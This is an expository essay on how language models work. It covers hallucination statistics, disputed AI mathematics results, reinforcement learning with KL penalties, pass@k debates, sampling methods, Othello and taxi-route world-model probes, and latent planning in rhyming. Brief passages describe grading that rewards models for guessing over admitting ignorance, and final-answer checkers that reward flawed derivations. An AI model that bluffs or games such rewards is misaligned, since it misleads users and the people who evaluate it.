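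The number of facts that occur exactly once in the training data gives an estimate of the missing mass, which is the probability that a new statement contains a fact absent from that data. If 200 of 1,000 training statements about birthdays give a fact that no other statement repeats, then about 20 per cent of new statements should give a birthday that is not in the training data. The statistician I. J. Good published this method in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. The theory thus predicts more false statements about obscure people than about famous ones, whose birthdays appear on thousands of pages.

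This successfully explains errors by what training rewards, but the explanation depends little on next-token prediction specifically. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* states that its analysis doesn't depend on next-word prediction or on transformers. A diffusion model that fitted the same text equally well would have the same trouble with birthdays.

The argument also doesn't explain why developers haven't trained the problem away by teaching models to admit ignorance. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* attributes this largely to grading. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday then has an expected score of 1/365 rather than zero, so a developer who wants high scores has a reason to prefer models that guess. If a wrong answer lost three points, guessing would raise the expected score only when the model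 was more than 75 per cent likely to be right. This part of the explanation therefore depends on how people choose to grade models as much as on statistics.

### Mathematics that nobody had written

Recent results in mathematics are harder to predict from the idea that models produce likely text. Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, a collection of difficult problems run by the research organisation Epoch AI. In 2025, the newly released GPT-5 Pro solved six Tier 4 problems, or 13 per cent, in one run. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98 per cent for the company's new model. The results table, which the software company Vellum reproduces, gives 97.6 per cent on a revised version of the set.

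Memorised answers could explain part of this score, but probably not all of it. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, the problems are not public, but OpenAI, which funded the benchmark, had access to 28 of the original 48 problems and their solutions. A model that had memorised those 28 answers and solved no other problems would have scored 58 per cent. The figure would be similar for the revised set only if Epoch AI still withholds a similar share of the problems.

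Open problems provide a stricter test because there should be no solution to remember, though this needs checking. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* recounts that an OpenAI executive claimed in October 2025 that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. GPT-5 had actually found solutions that other people had already published.

A year later, OpenAI made a far larger claim in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (6 October 2026), which announced a broad range of new results from an unreleased model. The release consisted of 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI withdrew three of them the next day because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction in the two that depended on it. Mint's *Why are mathematicians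 concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI revised 14 others.

Independent mathematicians have not verified the collection as a whole. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), about 42 per cent of the main results come with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects that most of the results are correct or fixable but that some proofs contain errors, perhaps serious ones.

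A Lean proof is much stronger evidence than a fluent manuscript, but someone must still check that the formal statement matches the paper's claim. In September, OpenAI published a solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof did not match the written one. Hansen thinks the Lean version probably solves the problem.

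If most of the checked results hold up, they would be consistent with the claim that the model computes conditional probabilities, since a correct proof can have a high probability given the problem. They would be evidence against the expectation that a text predictor produces only plausible imitations of proofs. A false proof can have the same style and vocabulary as a correct one, so resemblance to mathematical writing doesn't explain why a model produces the correct one. The sign error is the kind of mistake an imitator would make, but human mathematicians make it too.

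It would also help to know how much the successes depend on selecting from many attempts. If a model writes a thousand attempts and a computer discards the wrong ones, any correct proof will remain, even if the model rarely produces one and did so by luck. OpenAI says that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent, but Sutherland advises treating this as unverified until others can run the model, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*.

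The model's failures would be at least as informative as its successes. The model attempted roughly 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, and Sutherland has asked OpenAI to publish the ones it could not solve. Mathematicians could then run a test like the one McCoy and colleagues ran on ciphers, comparing solved and unsolved problems of similar difficulty to see whether the solved ones more closely resemble common exercises. If they did, the training text would help predict which problems the model fails on. Explaining how the model found a correct proof would still require knowing which steps it took.

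## Whether reinforcement learning leaves the description intact

A base model's probabilities estimate how existing text continues. After reinforcement learning, they also reflect which answers earned a reward, so it is less obvious what they measure.

When the reward comes from people's preferences, the reward model has to predict judgements on which people often disagree. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) reports that pairs of labellers agreed on which of two answers was better only 68 per cent of the time in one project and 72 per cent in another. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the answer instead. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this as one reason why reinforcement learning became central to reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1.

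### Reward with a penalty for drifting

If training maximised the average reward alone, the best possible model would give all its probability to the highest-scoring text. It would answer every request for a poem with the same poem. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse, and point out that even a perfect reward function wouldn't prevent it. The usual penalty for drifting from the base model does prevent it. Training then maximises

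average reward − β × divergence from the base model

where β sets the strength of the penalty and the divergence is the average of log(new probability ÷ base probability) over the texts that the new model writes. The distribution that maximises this quantity has a simple formula:

P\*(x) = P₀(x) × exp(r(x)/β) ÷ Z

Here x is a whole answer, r(x) is its reward, P₀ is the base model's probability and Z is the number that makes the new probabilities sum to 1. To see why, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

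r(x) = β × [log P\*(x) − log P₀(x) + log Z]

Substituting this into the quantity to be maximised cancels the P₀ terms and leaves

β log Z − β × divergence of the new model from P\*

The first term is the same for every model. A divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the maximum is at P\*. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof and traces the result to earlier work on control.

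Suppose a base model answers a question correctly 10 per cent of the time, and a checker gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. With β = 0.25, the formula multiplies the probability of each correct answer by exp(4), or about 54.6, and the probability of each wrong answer by 1, then divides both by Z. Before the division, the correct answers total 0.1 × 54.6 = 5.46 and the wrong ones 0.9, so Z is 6.36 and the share of correct answers rises to 5.46 ÷ 6.36, or about 86 per cent.

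The formula preserves the ratio between the probabilities of any two answers with the same reward. It can't raise a probability of zero, but a softmax gives every answer a probability above zero. With β = 0.05, a correct answer that the base model writes once in a million attempts would rise to a probability above 99 per cent. The formula therefore allows the new model to do often what the base model does rarely.

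### Predictor or policy?

Under the same formula, the probability of each next token is the base model's probability for that token, multiplied by the average of exp(r/β) over everything the base model might write afterwards, and rescaled so that the probabilities of all next tokens sum to 1.

Suppose the base model in the last example begins its answer with "So" 90 per cent of the time and "Check" 10 per cent of the time. It then reaches the correct answer 5 per cent of the time after "So" and 55 per cent after "Check", or 10 per cent overall. The average of exp(r/β) is 3.68 after "So" and 30.48 after "Check". Multiplying these by 0.9 and 0.1 gives 3.31 and 3.05. The second figure is 48 per cent of their total, so the probability of "Check" rises from 10 to 48 per cent.

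If "Check" follows such questions in a tenth of existing text, 48 per cent is a bad estimate of how text continues. The new figures also depend on a setting the developer chose. The share of correct answers would be 23 per cent with β = 1 and over 99.9 per cent with β = 0.1, even though the base model trained on the same text in both cases.

Korbak and colleagues suggest treating the new probabilities as a Bayesian update. The base model is the prior, or starting distribution, and exp(r/β) serves as the evidence. We can picture a grader who passes every correct answer from the base model and passes a wrong one with probability exp(−4), or 1.8 per cent. Of the answers that pass, 86 per cent are correct. The new model's probabilities are conditional on both the prompt and a pass from this grader.

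On this reading, a defender of the conditional-probability view can say that the trained model still predicts text, namely the text that would pass a filter. But the grader is imaginary, with β determining how lenient it is, and nobody had to collect passed answers for the model to imitate. Korbak and colleagues distinguish a generative model, which should reproduce the variety of a whole distribution, from a policy, which should choose the best action. The trained model remains a predictor of text when β is very large and becomes a policy as β approaches zero.

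"RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference" concludes that Bayesian inference is a better framework than reinforcement learning for this kind of training. Maximising reward without a penalty for drifting from the original model makes the model collapse onto a few high-reward outputs, while other methods that only reduce the divergence from a target distribution work well. The argument is reasonable for chatbots, which need to write in varied ways, but less persuasive for a sum with one right answer.

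Actual training also departs from the formula. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) accepts the Bayesian reading but cautions that an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping once the model has drifted a certain distance from its starting point. Some recent methods that train on checked answers omit the penalty. Without it, every distribution that puts all its probability on correct answers is equally good, and which one the model approaches depends on the algorithm and on when training stops.

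The New Atlantis' *The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over* argued in 2024 that reinforcement learning would make the "next-word predictor" description increasingly unhelpful. This has held up well as a claim about what the probabilities estimate. But the training doesn't necessarily make a model more capable. The same essay notes that GPT-4's score on a microeconomics exam fell from 90 per cent to 77 per cent after preference training, though its results across a wider set of tests changed little.

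### Success within k attempts

Researchers disagree about whether training on checked answers gives a model new abilities or makes it use existing ones more reliably. Much of the evidence depends on a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If the chance of success on each attempt is p, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that solves a problem in 2 per cent of attempts has an over 99 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Consider a test with two problems. A base model solves each of them in 2 per cent of attempts, while a trained model solves the first in 90 per cent and never solves the second. With one attempt per problem, the trained model scores 45 per cent and the base model 2 per cent. With 256 attempts, the base model scores over 99 per cent and the trained model only 50. The score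 for 256 attempts overstates how useful the base model is, because a user without a checker can't tell which of the 256 answers is correct. But it is a fair test of whether the base model could produce a correct solution.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied this measure to Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion. The six mathematics benchmarks ranged from school problems (GSM8K) to competition problems (AIME 2024). The models trained with reinforcement learning did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them on all six benchmarks as the number of attempts grew. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts. In a separate training run, accuracy on the training problems rose from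 26.1 to 42.5 per cent for one attempt, while the score for 256 attempts fell. Tests on programming and problems with pictures showed the same pattern.

Lucky guesses could inflate the base models' scores. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23 per cent of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems that the base model solved. They found at least one valid derivation for 24 of 25 problems from GSM8K, and for 5 of 6 from AIME. In programming, guessing has almost no chance of producing code that passes a set of tests. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain the overall pattern.

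Yue and colleagues also claim that the trained model's lines of reasoning already exist in the base model's distribution. They tested this on two AIME problems and found that the base model gave the trained model's answers about as high a probability as its own most probable answers. Two problems are a very small sample, and because the base model gives every text some probability, whether a line of reasoning "already exists" in its distribution is a matter of degree.

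Concentration alone doesn't easily explain the fall in the score for 256 attempts. The formula for P\* raises the chance of a correct answer on every problem that the base model solves only some of the time. Under that formula pass@k should never fall, so real training must be doing something else. One likely cause is that all problems share a single set of parameters, so an adjustment that helps with one can harm another. Even the penalty didn't help in Yue and colleagues' experiment, where a run with β = 0.001 did about as well as a run without the penalty when given one attempt, and much worse when given 128.

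Yue and colleagues also tested a model fine-tuned on solutions written by a stronger model, and this one did beat its base model at every number of attempts. Their measure can therefore detect an expansion of abilities, which makes their negative result for reinforcement learning more informative.

### Sharpening a base model without training

If reinforcement learning only concentrates probability on answers that are already likely under the base model, a better way of sampling from the base model might have the same effect. Karan and Du (2025) tried this in *Reasoning with Sampling* by raising the probability of each whole answer to the fourth power and rescaling the results to sum to 1. An answer twice as probable as another then becomes sixteen times as probable. The method uses no reward, so it helps only if the base model tends to give correct solutions higher probabilities than wrong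 ones.

This differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens one token at a time. Suppose one answer starts with "Factor" and has probability 0.4, while three answers start with "Guess" and have probability 0.2 each. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities of the first words, 0.4 and 0.6, and rescales them to sum to 1, so "Factor" gets 0.16 ÷ 0.52, or 31 per cent. Squaring the probabilities of whole answers instead gives 0.16 for "Factor" and 3 × 0.04 = 0.12 for "Guess", so "Factor" gets 57 per cent. The first word's probability then depends on how probable each answer after it is.

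Nobody can compute this distribution exactly, because Z is a sum over every possible answer. Karan and Du approximate it by repeated revision. The software writes a block of text, picks a random earlier position and has the model rewrite everything from there. It then decides whether to keep the new version by comparing the probabilities of the two versions, corrected for how likely the model is to propose each. Ten revisions per block made the model generate about nine times as many tokens as usual.

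With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the sampler raised accuracy on 500 competition-style problems (MATH500) from 49.6 to 74.8 per cent, close to the 78.5 per cent of a version trained with reinforcement learning. But lowering the temperature alone reached 69.0 per cent, so most of the gain didn't require the sampler. On programming problems, the sampler scored 57.3 per cent and the trained version 53.7 per cent. The sampler's lead was larger with Phi-3.5-mini, partly because reinforcement learning on mathematics had made that model worse at programming. *Power-SMC* (2026) reports a sampler with the same target that runs 7 to 40 times faster and does at least as well in 13 of 16 comparisons.

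The results are different on harder problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. Reinforcement learning raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's score on these problems from 10.0 to 19.3 per cent with one attempt. In the paper's AIME tests, Karan and Du's sampler brought no consistent gain. On MATH500, it recovered only 18 to 27 per cent of the gain from reinforcement learning for three pairs of models. These findings differ from Karan and Du's partly because Zhang and colleagues measured gains relative to ordinary sampling at a temperature of 0.6.

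They then built a hybrid that samples from the base model whenever the base and trained models rank the same next token first, and otherwise uses the trained model's first choice. The first choices differed at only about 4 per cent of positions, yet the hybrid scored 18.4 per cent, achieving 90.5 per cent of the trained model's gain over the base model. Each token taken from the trained model changes the text on which every later probability depends, and the hybrid's answers were almost twice as long as the base model's.

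Simple imitation recovered much less. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", as the trained model usually does, raised its score to 13.2 per cent. Using the base model's own first choice at the points of disagreement gave 14.7 per cent. Inserting "Wait" at fixed kinds of places, to prompt the model to check its work, lowered the score to 4.5 per cent. So the gain required particular tokens at particular points, most of them ordinary words. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) report in *Sample Where You Struggle* that the sharpened distribution also departs from the base model mainly at a few uncertain positions. Sharpening and reinforcement learning therefore both change few choices, but the changes from reinforcement learning were more useful on the AIME problems.

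| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% | 19.0% |
| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% | 41.7% |
| 64 | 43.3% | 51.9% | 54.7% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% | 67.5% |

The table shows a larger run of the same experiment. The trained model's lead over the base model disappears at 256 attempts, as Yue and colleagues would predict, but the hybrid solves more problems than the trained model. The trained model's choices can therefore contribute more than its own score shows. Zhang and colleagues rightly don't claim that the base model could not have produced the hybrid's solutions. The hybrid's lead over the base model could be chance, and the hybrid runs two networks for every token.

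### From reliable steps to longer solutions

In practice, reinforcement learning has trouble with problems that the model never solves during training. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain why this happens with GRPO, a common algorithm. GRPO generates several answers to a problem and compares each reward with the group's average. If every answer fails, all the rewards are zero and so is their average, so the comparison gives no indication of how to adjust the parameters. The formula for P\* could raise the probability of a one-in-a-million answer above 99 per cent, but an algorithm that generates eight answers will almost never produce it.

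A model might still learn to solve long problems by getting better at the individual steps. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers a solution with five steps, each of which succeeds independently 30 per cent of the time. All five succeed in 0.3⁵, or 0.24 per cent, of attempts. If training raises each step's success rate to 70 per cent, the whole solution succeeds in 17 per cent of attempts. For a ten-step solution, the same improvement raises the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts from 0.15 per cent to 99.9 per cent.

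Wang and colleagues tested this with invented algebra. In one system, a model combines two rows of letters by adding their positions in the alphabet, counting from A = 0 and wrapping round after Z, so "A, C, Z" and "B, B, C" make "B, D, B". They trained models only on single operations and tested them on chains of two to five. The original models failed some problems in all 128 attempts. After training, the models solved 22.6 per cent of these problems in at least one attempt in eight, with an average success rate of about 60 per cent.

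They call this a new capability. That label is debatable, because a model that fails 128 times could still have a 2 per cent success rate, in which case it would almost certainly succeed within 256 attempts. But much of the dispute is about whether to count individual steps or complete solutions. The training concentrated probability on steps the models could sometimes do, so they completed chains of steps that they had almost never completed before. It also made the Llama and Gemma models worse at some operations they had previously done well.

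Other experiments give conflicting results on how far such combination goes. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025), Park, Kaur and Arora studied a game in which a model must combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. After reinforcement learning, models could handle more numbers than in training and used expressions with new structures. In *Composition-RL* (2026), a small model trained on problems made by linking two others reached 69 per cent accuracy on chains of three, compared with 40 per cent when trained on the separate problems. However, *OMEGA* (2025) found strong gains on individual mathematical skills but none on problems that combined greatest common divisors with the roots of polynomials. On problems that needed a new strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings.

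Longer training may also matter. Zhang and colleagues list ProRL, a 2025 project whose title claims that prolonged reinforcement learning "expands reasoning boundaries", among the work opposing Yue and colleagues. Cai and colleagues raised the average score for 256 attempts by 9.8 percentage points over the original models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by half a point. But they first fine-tuned each model on a few solutions from a stronger teacher model, so the gain isn't evidence for reinforcement learning alone. These experiments mostly used models with no more than about 30 billion parameters. Outsiders can't repeat them on the strongest commercial systems because the developers generally don't release the base models.

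### What the two sides can claim

Supporters of the conditional-probability view can keep their description of the output. The chain rule still holds, anyone with the parameters can still calculate the probability of any answer, and Dullien's definition of safety still applies. They can also point out that most of the token choices in Zhang and colleagues' experiment stayed the same. But they can no longer say that asking a chatbot a question amounts to asking which words are likely to follow in human text. Shanahan gave that account of a bare model, and it leaves out the reward for a model trained with reinforcement learning. Text frequencies still matter, as o1's trouble with unlikely answers showed, but they are no longer enough to predict what the model will write.

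Reinforcement learning can make a token more probable because of the result it leads to, even if people rarely write it at that point. This gives critics a better reason to call the next-token description incomplete than the argument that developers changed the product's purpose. But the evidence counts against Piper's stronger claim that nearly all of a chatbot's intelligent behaviour comes from later training. Within 256 attempts, the base model in Zhang and colleagues' experiment reached the right answer to about as many competition problems as the trained model, although some of those answers may have been guesses.

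The reward, like the text-prediction loss, doesn't determine how a model reaches its answers. A checker that tests only the final number gives the same reward to a valid derivation as to one with two errors that cancel out.

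## What experiments find inside: states of the world and words prepared in advance

A language model writes one token at a time, but its activations could still represent more than the next token. Researchers have tested this by searching activations for the current state of whatever a sequence describes, such as the position in a board game, and for words the model has not yet written.

### What a predictor has to keep

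Suppose someone picks one of two coins at random and tosses it repeatedly. One coin is fair, and the other lands heads 80 per cent of the time. The biased coin produces two heads followed by a tail with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128, and the fair coin with probability 0.125. After such a run, the chance that the coin is biased is 0.128 ÷ 0.253, or 51 per cent, and the chance of heads on the next toss is 0.51 × 0.8 + 0.49 × 0.5, or 65 per cent. The order of the three tosses does not affect either result. Someone who remembers only the 51 per cent can predict all later tosses as well as someone who remembers the whole run.

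That figure is a belief state, which means a summary of the past that suffices to predict the future of a sequence as well as possible. (The term comes from probability theory and doesn't imply anything like a human belief.) Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, define it by a condition equivalent to this one:

P(all later tokens | belief state) = P(all later tokens | all tokens so far)

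A perfect predictor needs the information in a belief state. If two pasts give different probabilities for the text that follows, then by the chain rule the correct next-token probabilities must differ, either immediately or after a few more tokens. A network that had lost the distinction between the two pasts would give the same probabilities for both, so it would be wrong for at least one.

But a transformer doesn't have to store this information as a summary, because attention lets it extract what it needs from any earlier position at each step. So, as Teoh and colleagues point out, even perfect next-token prediction doesn't guarantee that the vector at the latest position is a belief state. Only experiments can show whether trained networks form such summaries.

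### A board that nobody described

The best-known experiment used the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc can change colour many times in a game, so a list of the occupied squares isn't enough to tell which moves are legal.

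In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on 20 million games of Othello made up of random legal moves. Each token named the square of one move. The network received no rules, no picture of the board and no information about which squares were neighbours. After training, its most probable next move was illegal in only 0.01 per cent of cases, compared with 93 per cent before training. Memorised games can't explain this, because when the researchers removed from the training data every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves, a quarter of all possible games, the error rate on unseen games rose only to 0.02 per cent.

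If moves are random, the board and the player whose turn it is form a belief state, because the order of earlier moves has no further effect on the game. Li and colleagues trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. A linear probe, which takes weighted sums of the activations, was wrong for at least 20 per cent of squares. A probe with an extra layer was wrong for only 1.7 per cent at the network's seventh layer. The same kind of probe was wrong for about 26 per cent when applied to an untrained network, so the probe could not have worked out the board by itself.

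In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) showed that the linear probe had failed because it was trained to detect the wrong property, the colour of each disc. A linear probe trained to detect whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent got 99.6 per cent of squares right. A disc is black if it belongs to the player about to move and that player is black, or if it belongs to the opponent and the player about to move is white. This combination is an "exclusive or", which a weighted sum can't compute. Predicting legal moves doesn't require the colours, since the rules are the same for both players.

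The two teams then tested whether the network uses this information. In 1,000 positions, Nanda and colleagues added a vector to the activations, meant to change a disc from "yours" to "mine". They compared the legal moves on the altered board with the same number of the network's most probable moves, and counted every move that appeared in only one of the two lists as an error. The average was 2.72 errors without the added vector and 0.10 with it. Nanda and colleagues recount that Li and colleagues' version of the test worked even for boards that no legal game can reach. The network could not have seen these boards in training, so it must compute legal moves from something like a board and not only from remembered games.

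The board still doesn't explain everything the network does. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the thirtieth move, a complete set of legal moves often appears in an earlier layer than a fully correct board does. They suggest that simpler rules may suffice late in the game, when most of the remaining empty squares are legal. But changing the board representation at that stage still changed the predicted moves, with 0.11 errors on average, so the network seems to use both the board and some shortcut.

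Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, extended the work to seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and recovered the board's layout with up to 99 per cent accuracy. The original result is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of one small network, but Othello is still a tiny world with fixed rules.

### When the state is uncertain

The moves of an Othello game determine the board exactly. Most sequences, like the coin tosses, leave some uncertainty about what produced them, so their belief states consist of probabilities.

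Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream*, trained transformers on symbols from simple random processes with hidden states. At each step, a process emits a symbol and may move to another state, and an observer sees only the symbols. If there are three hidden states, the observer's belief about the current state is three probabilities that sum to 1, so it can be drawn as a point in a triangle. Each new symbol moves the point according to Bayes' rule. For one of the processes, the points that can occur form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

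The researchers recorded the network's final vectors for all possible inputs and looked for a two-dimensional view of them that matched the belief states. They found one that closely resembled the predicted fractal. The training data contained no labels for the hidden states and no mention of a triangle. The match is harder to dismiss than a probe's success on a yes-or-no question because the fractal has much more detail to match.

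It still shows only that the information is present. Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in Feedback*, tested whether a network uses it. They trained transformers on two random processes, each of which takes the other's output as its input. A linear probe recovered the belief about each process, explaining at least 99.2 per cent of the variation. The researchers then replaced the part of the vector that encoded the belief about one process with the corresponding part from a different sequence. If the network used the belief, its predictions should have moved to those that Bayes' rule gives for the altered belief. The replacement closed about 98 per cent of the gap. Mixing the old and new beliefs produced intermediate predictions, as expected if the network computes its output from the belief. The intervention did not work for some other processes, so the result doesn't hold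 in general, even for small artificial examples.

Storing a separate belief for each process also takes far fewer numbers. For ten processes with three hidden states each, a table of probabilities for every combination of states needs 3¹⁰ − 1 = 59,048 numbers. If the beliefs about the processes are independent, 20 numbers are enough, two for each process. Ehrlich and colleagues found that the size of the networks' representation grew in proportion to the number of processes, as it would with separate beliefs.

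### The same predictions from different insides

*Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026), from a group in Leipzig, shows how a transformer can compute a belief state. A walker on a grid takes 20 steps, each to the left, right, up or down, and must end at a given point. The transformer is trained on the first eight moves of such walks. Suppose the walker has to return to its starting point and is two squares to the right of it after eight steps. It can get there in 3,136 ways, but the probabilities of its future moves are the same after all of them. The next move has a 34 per cent chance of being left, 24 per cent each for up and down, and 17 per cent for right. The position and the number of steps taken are therefore a belief state.

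The researchers trained small transformers on three versions of the task. In one the walker returned to the start, in another it ended at either of two points, and in the third there were obstacles in its way. The first attention step did something very simple in all three:

1. It gave almost equal weight to every move so far.
2. For each move, it added a vector for the direction and a vector for the time. The vectors for left and right pointed in opposite directions, as did those for up and down.
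3. In the average, opposite moves cancelled.

For example, after "right, right, up, left", the walker is one square to the right of the start and one above it. Dividing by the four steps gives an average move of 0.25 squares right and 0.25 squares up. This average and the number of steps determine the position, but not the order of the moves.

After this step, the geometry of the vectors had a similarity of 0.95 to 0.97 between the versions of the task, where 1 means identical, except that the similarity was lower for the smallest network on the version with obstacles. Later steps turned the shared representation into the different probabilities that each version required. The vectors also contained information that wasn't needed to predict the next move. At three positions, the obstacles left the walker only two moves, up and down, and the probabilities of these moves were the same at all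 three. The network still represented the three positions differently, although the difference could matter only for later moves.

The group also trained 60 recurrent networks, which have a working memory instead of attention. Like the transformers, they reached the lowest possible loss. Probes could recover the position and time from them too, but the recurrent networks mixed this information with other variation and never isolated it as a separate stage. The two kinds of network had learned from the same data and gave the same conditional probabilities, but they computed them differently, as the table of sums and the adder did with their answers.

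### A street map with flyovers

Networks can also predict well without a coherent model of what they predict. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa and colleagues (2024) generated turn-by-turn routes between the start and end points of real taxi rides in Manhattan, and trained transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters on them. The models became good at planning routes, and nearly all their next turns were legal. The researchers reconstructed the street map that each model's output implied. The maps bore little resemblance to Manhattan, and included streets with impossible orientations and flyovers above other roads.

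Teoh and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with 91 million random routes and more training. They trained an ordinary transformer and a second one with an extra objective, NextLat, which requires the network to predict its next final-layer vector from the current one and the next token. This encourages the network to keep a belief state in that vector.

| Test | Ordinary training | With NextLat | True map |
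|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable next turn is legal | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Whole route is valid for a new pair of points | 97.0% | 98.7% | 100% |
| Two routes to the same place get the same continuation | 65% | 71% | 100% |
| Route is valid despite frequent detours | 85% | 95% | 100% |

For the third test, the researchers gave a model two routes that reached the same intersection on the way to the same destination. With a true map, it shouldn't matter how the taxi reached the intersection. The score of 65 per cent overstates the problem somewhat, because two different continuations may both be valid. A complementary test uses routes that end at different places. As *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) describes it, a model should give a turn a probability above 1 per cent after the route where the turn is legal, and below 1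 per cent after the route where it isn't.

The detour test is more informative. The researchers replaced 75 per cent of the model's chosen turns with random legal ones, which took the taxi along unusual routes. The ordinary model then failed on 15 per cent of trips instead of 3 per cent, so it must have relied partly on patterns in typical routes. It still completed 85 per cent of trips, which would be hard without a fairly good representation of where the taxi was. These results fit a partial and inconsistent map better than a perfect map or no map.

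The difference from Othello may arise partly because training corrects mistakes about the board more strongly than mistakes about the map. A network that represents one Othello disc wrongly will often predict an illegal move soon afterwards, and training will correct the error. A model that represents one intersection in two different ways can still give a legal turn in both cases, so the training loss barely changes. This explanation is plausible, but these experiments didn't test it.

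Johannes Kepler described the shapes of planetary orbits, and Isaac Newton later explained them by a law of gravitational force. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) tested whether a transformer trained to predict orbits had learned anything like Newton's law. If it had learned Newtonian mechanics, it should extrapolate correctly from a few examples of forces. According to the summary in *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), the transformer predicted orbits very accurately, but no gravitational forces emerged in its representations, even after training on up to 20 billion tokens.

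This is good evidence that a network can predict accurately without learning the underlying law. It doesn't conflict with the argument for belief states, which requires only that a perfect predictor have enough information about the past. A planet's position, velocity and orbital shape may be enough to predict where it goes next, and a network that has them need not calculate any force. We can't tell from the argument which concepts a network will use, or whether they will suit a new task.

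*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* also reports that when Othello models had to extrapolate from a few examples, they tended to treat boards with the same legal moves as alike, even if the discs were in different places. A network can therefore represent the board accurately and use that representation to predict moves, yet rely on a coarser description of the game when learning new tasks.

By contrast, *From Next Token Prediction to (STRIPS) World Models* (Núñez-Molina, Gómez and Geffner, 2025) shows that next-token training can produce a world model good enough for planning. The researchers trained transformers on sequences of actions from five standard planning problems, in which each action has conditions and effects. Opening a locked door, for instance, might require a key and leave the door open. The training data contained only the actions and whether each was possible. The researchers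 extracted explicit rules from the trained networks, and ordinary planning software could use these rules to solve problems with new starting points and goals. The most reliable network had a modified form of attention that favours the most recent relevant action, and it also learned from examples of impossible actions, which a taxi's route doesn't provide. The design of the network and the data therefore seem to matter a good deal.

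### Choosing "an" before "accountant"

Tracking the present state of a game is different from preparing something to write later. In English, for example, a writer choosing between "a" and "an" needs to know the word that follows. Suppose a sentence about someone who handles financial records will continue with "an accountant" 90 per cent of the time and "a bookkeeper" 10 per cent. The correct probability of "an" is then 90 per cent, so predicting even the next token well can require information about the token after it.

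Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found evidence that a model can represent a word further ahead. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) describes their 2025 study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes rhyming couplets. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers found an internal representation of "rabbit" before the model wrote that word. When they changed this representation, the model ended the line with a different word and also changed the words leading up to it.

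Hanna and Ameisen turned this into a definition of latent planning with two conditions. The first, which they call forward planning, is that the model has an internal representation of a later word that causes it to write that word. The second, backward planning, is that the same representation also causes it to write text that prepares for the word.

The second condition excludes many cases where a model merely has information early. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. But it would write "is" whichever city came next, so "Austin" need not have influenced the choice of "is". In "an accountant", by contrast, the noun determines whether the article is "a" or "an".

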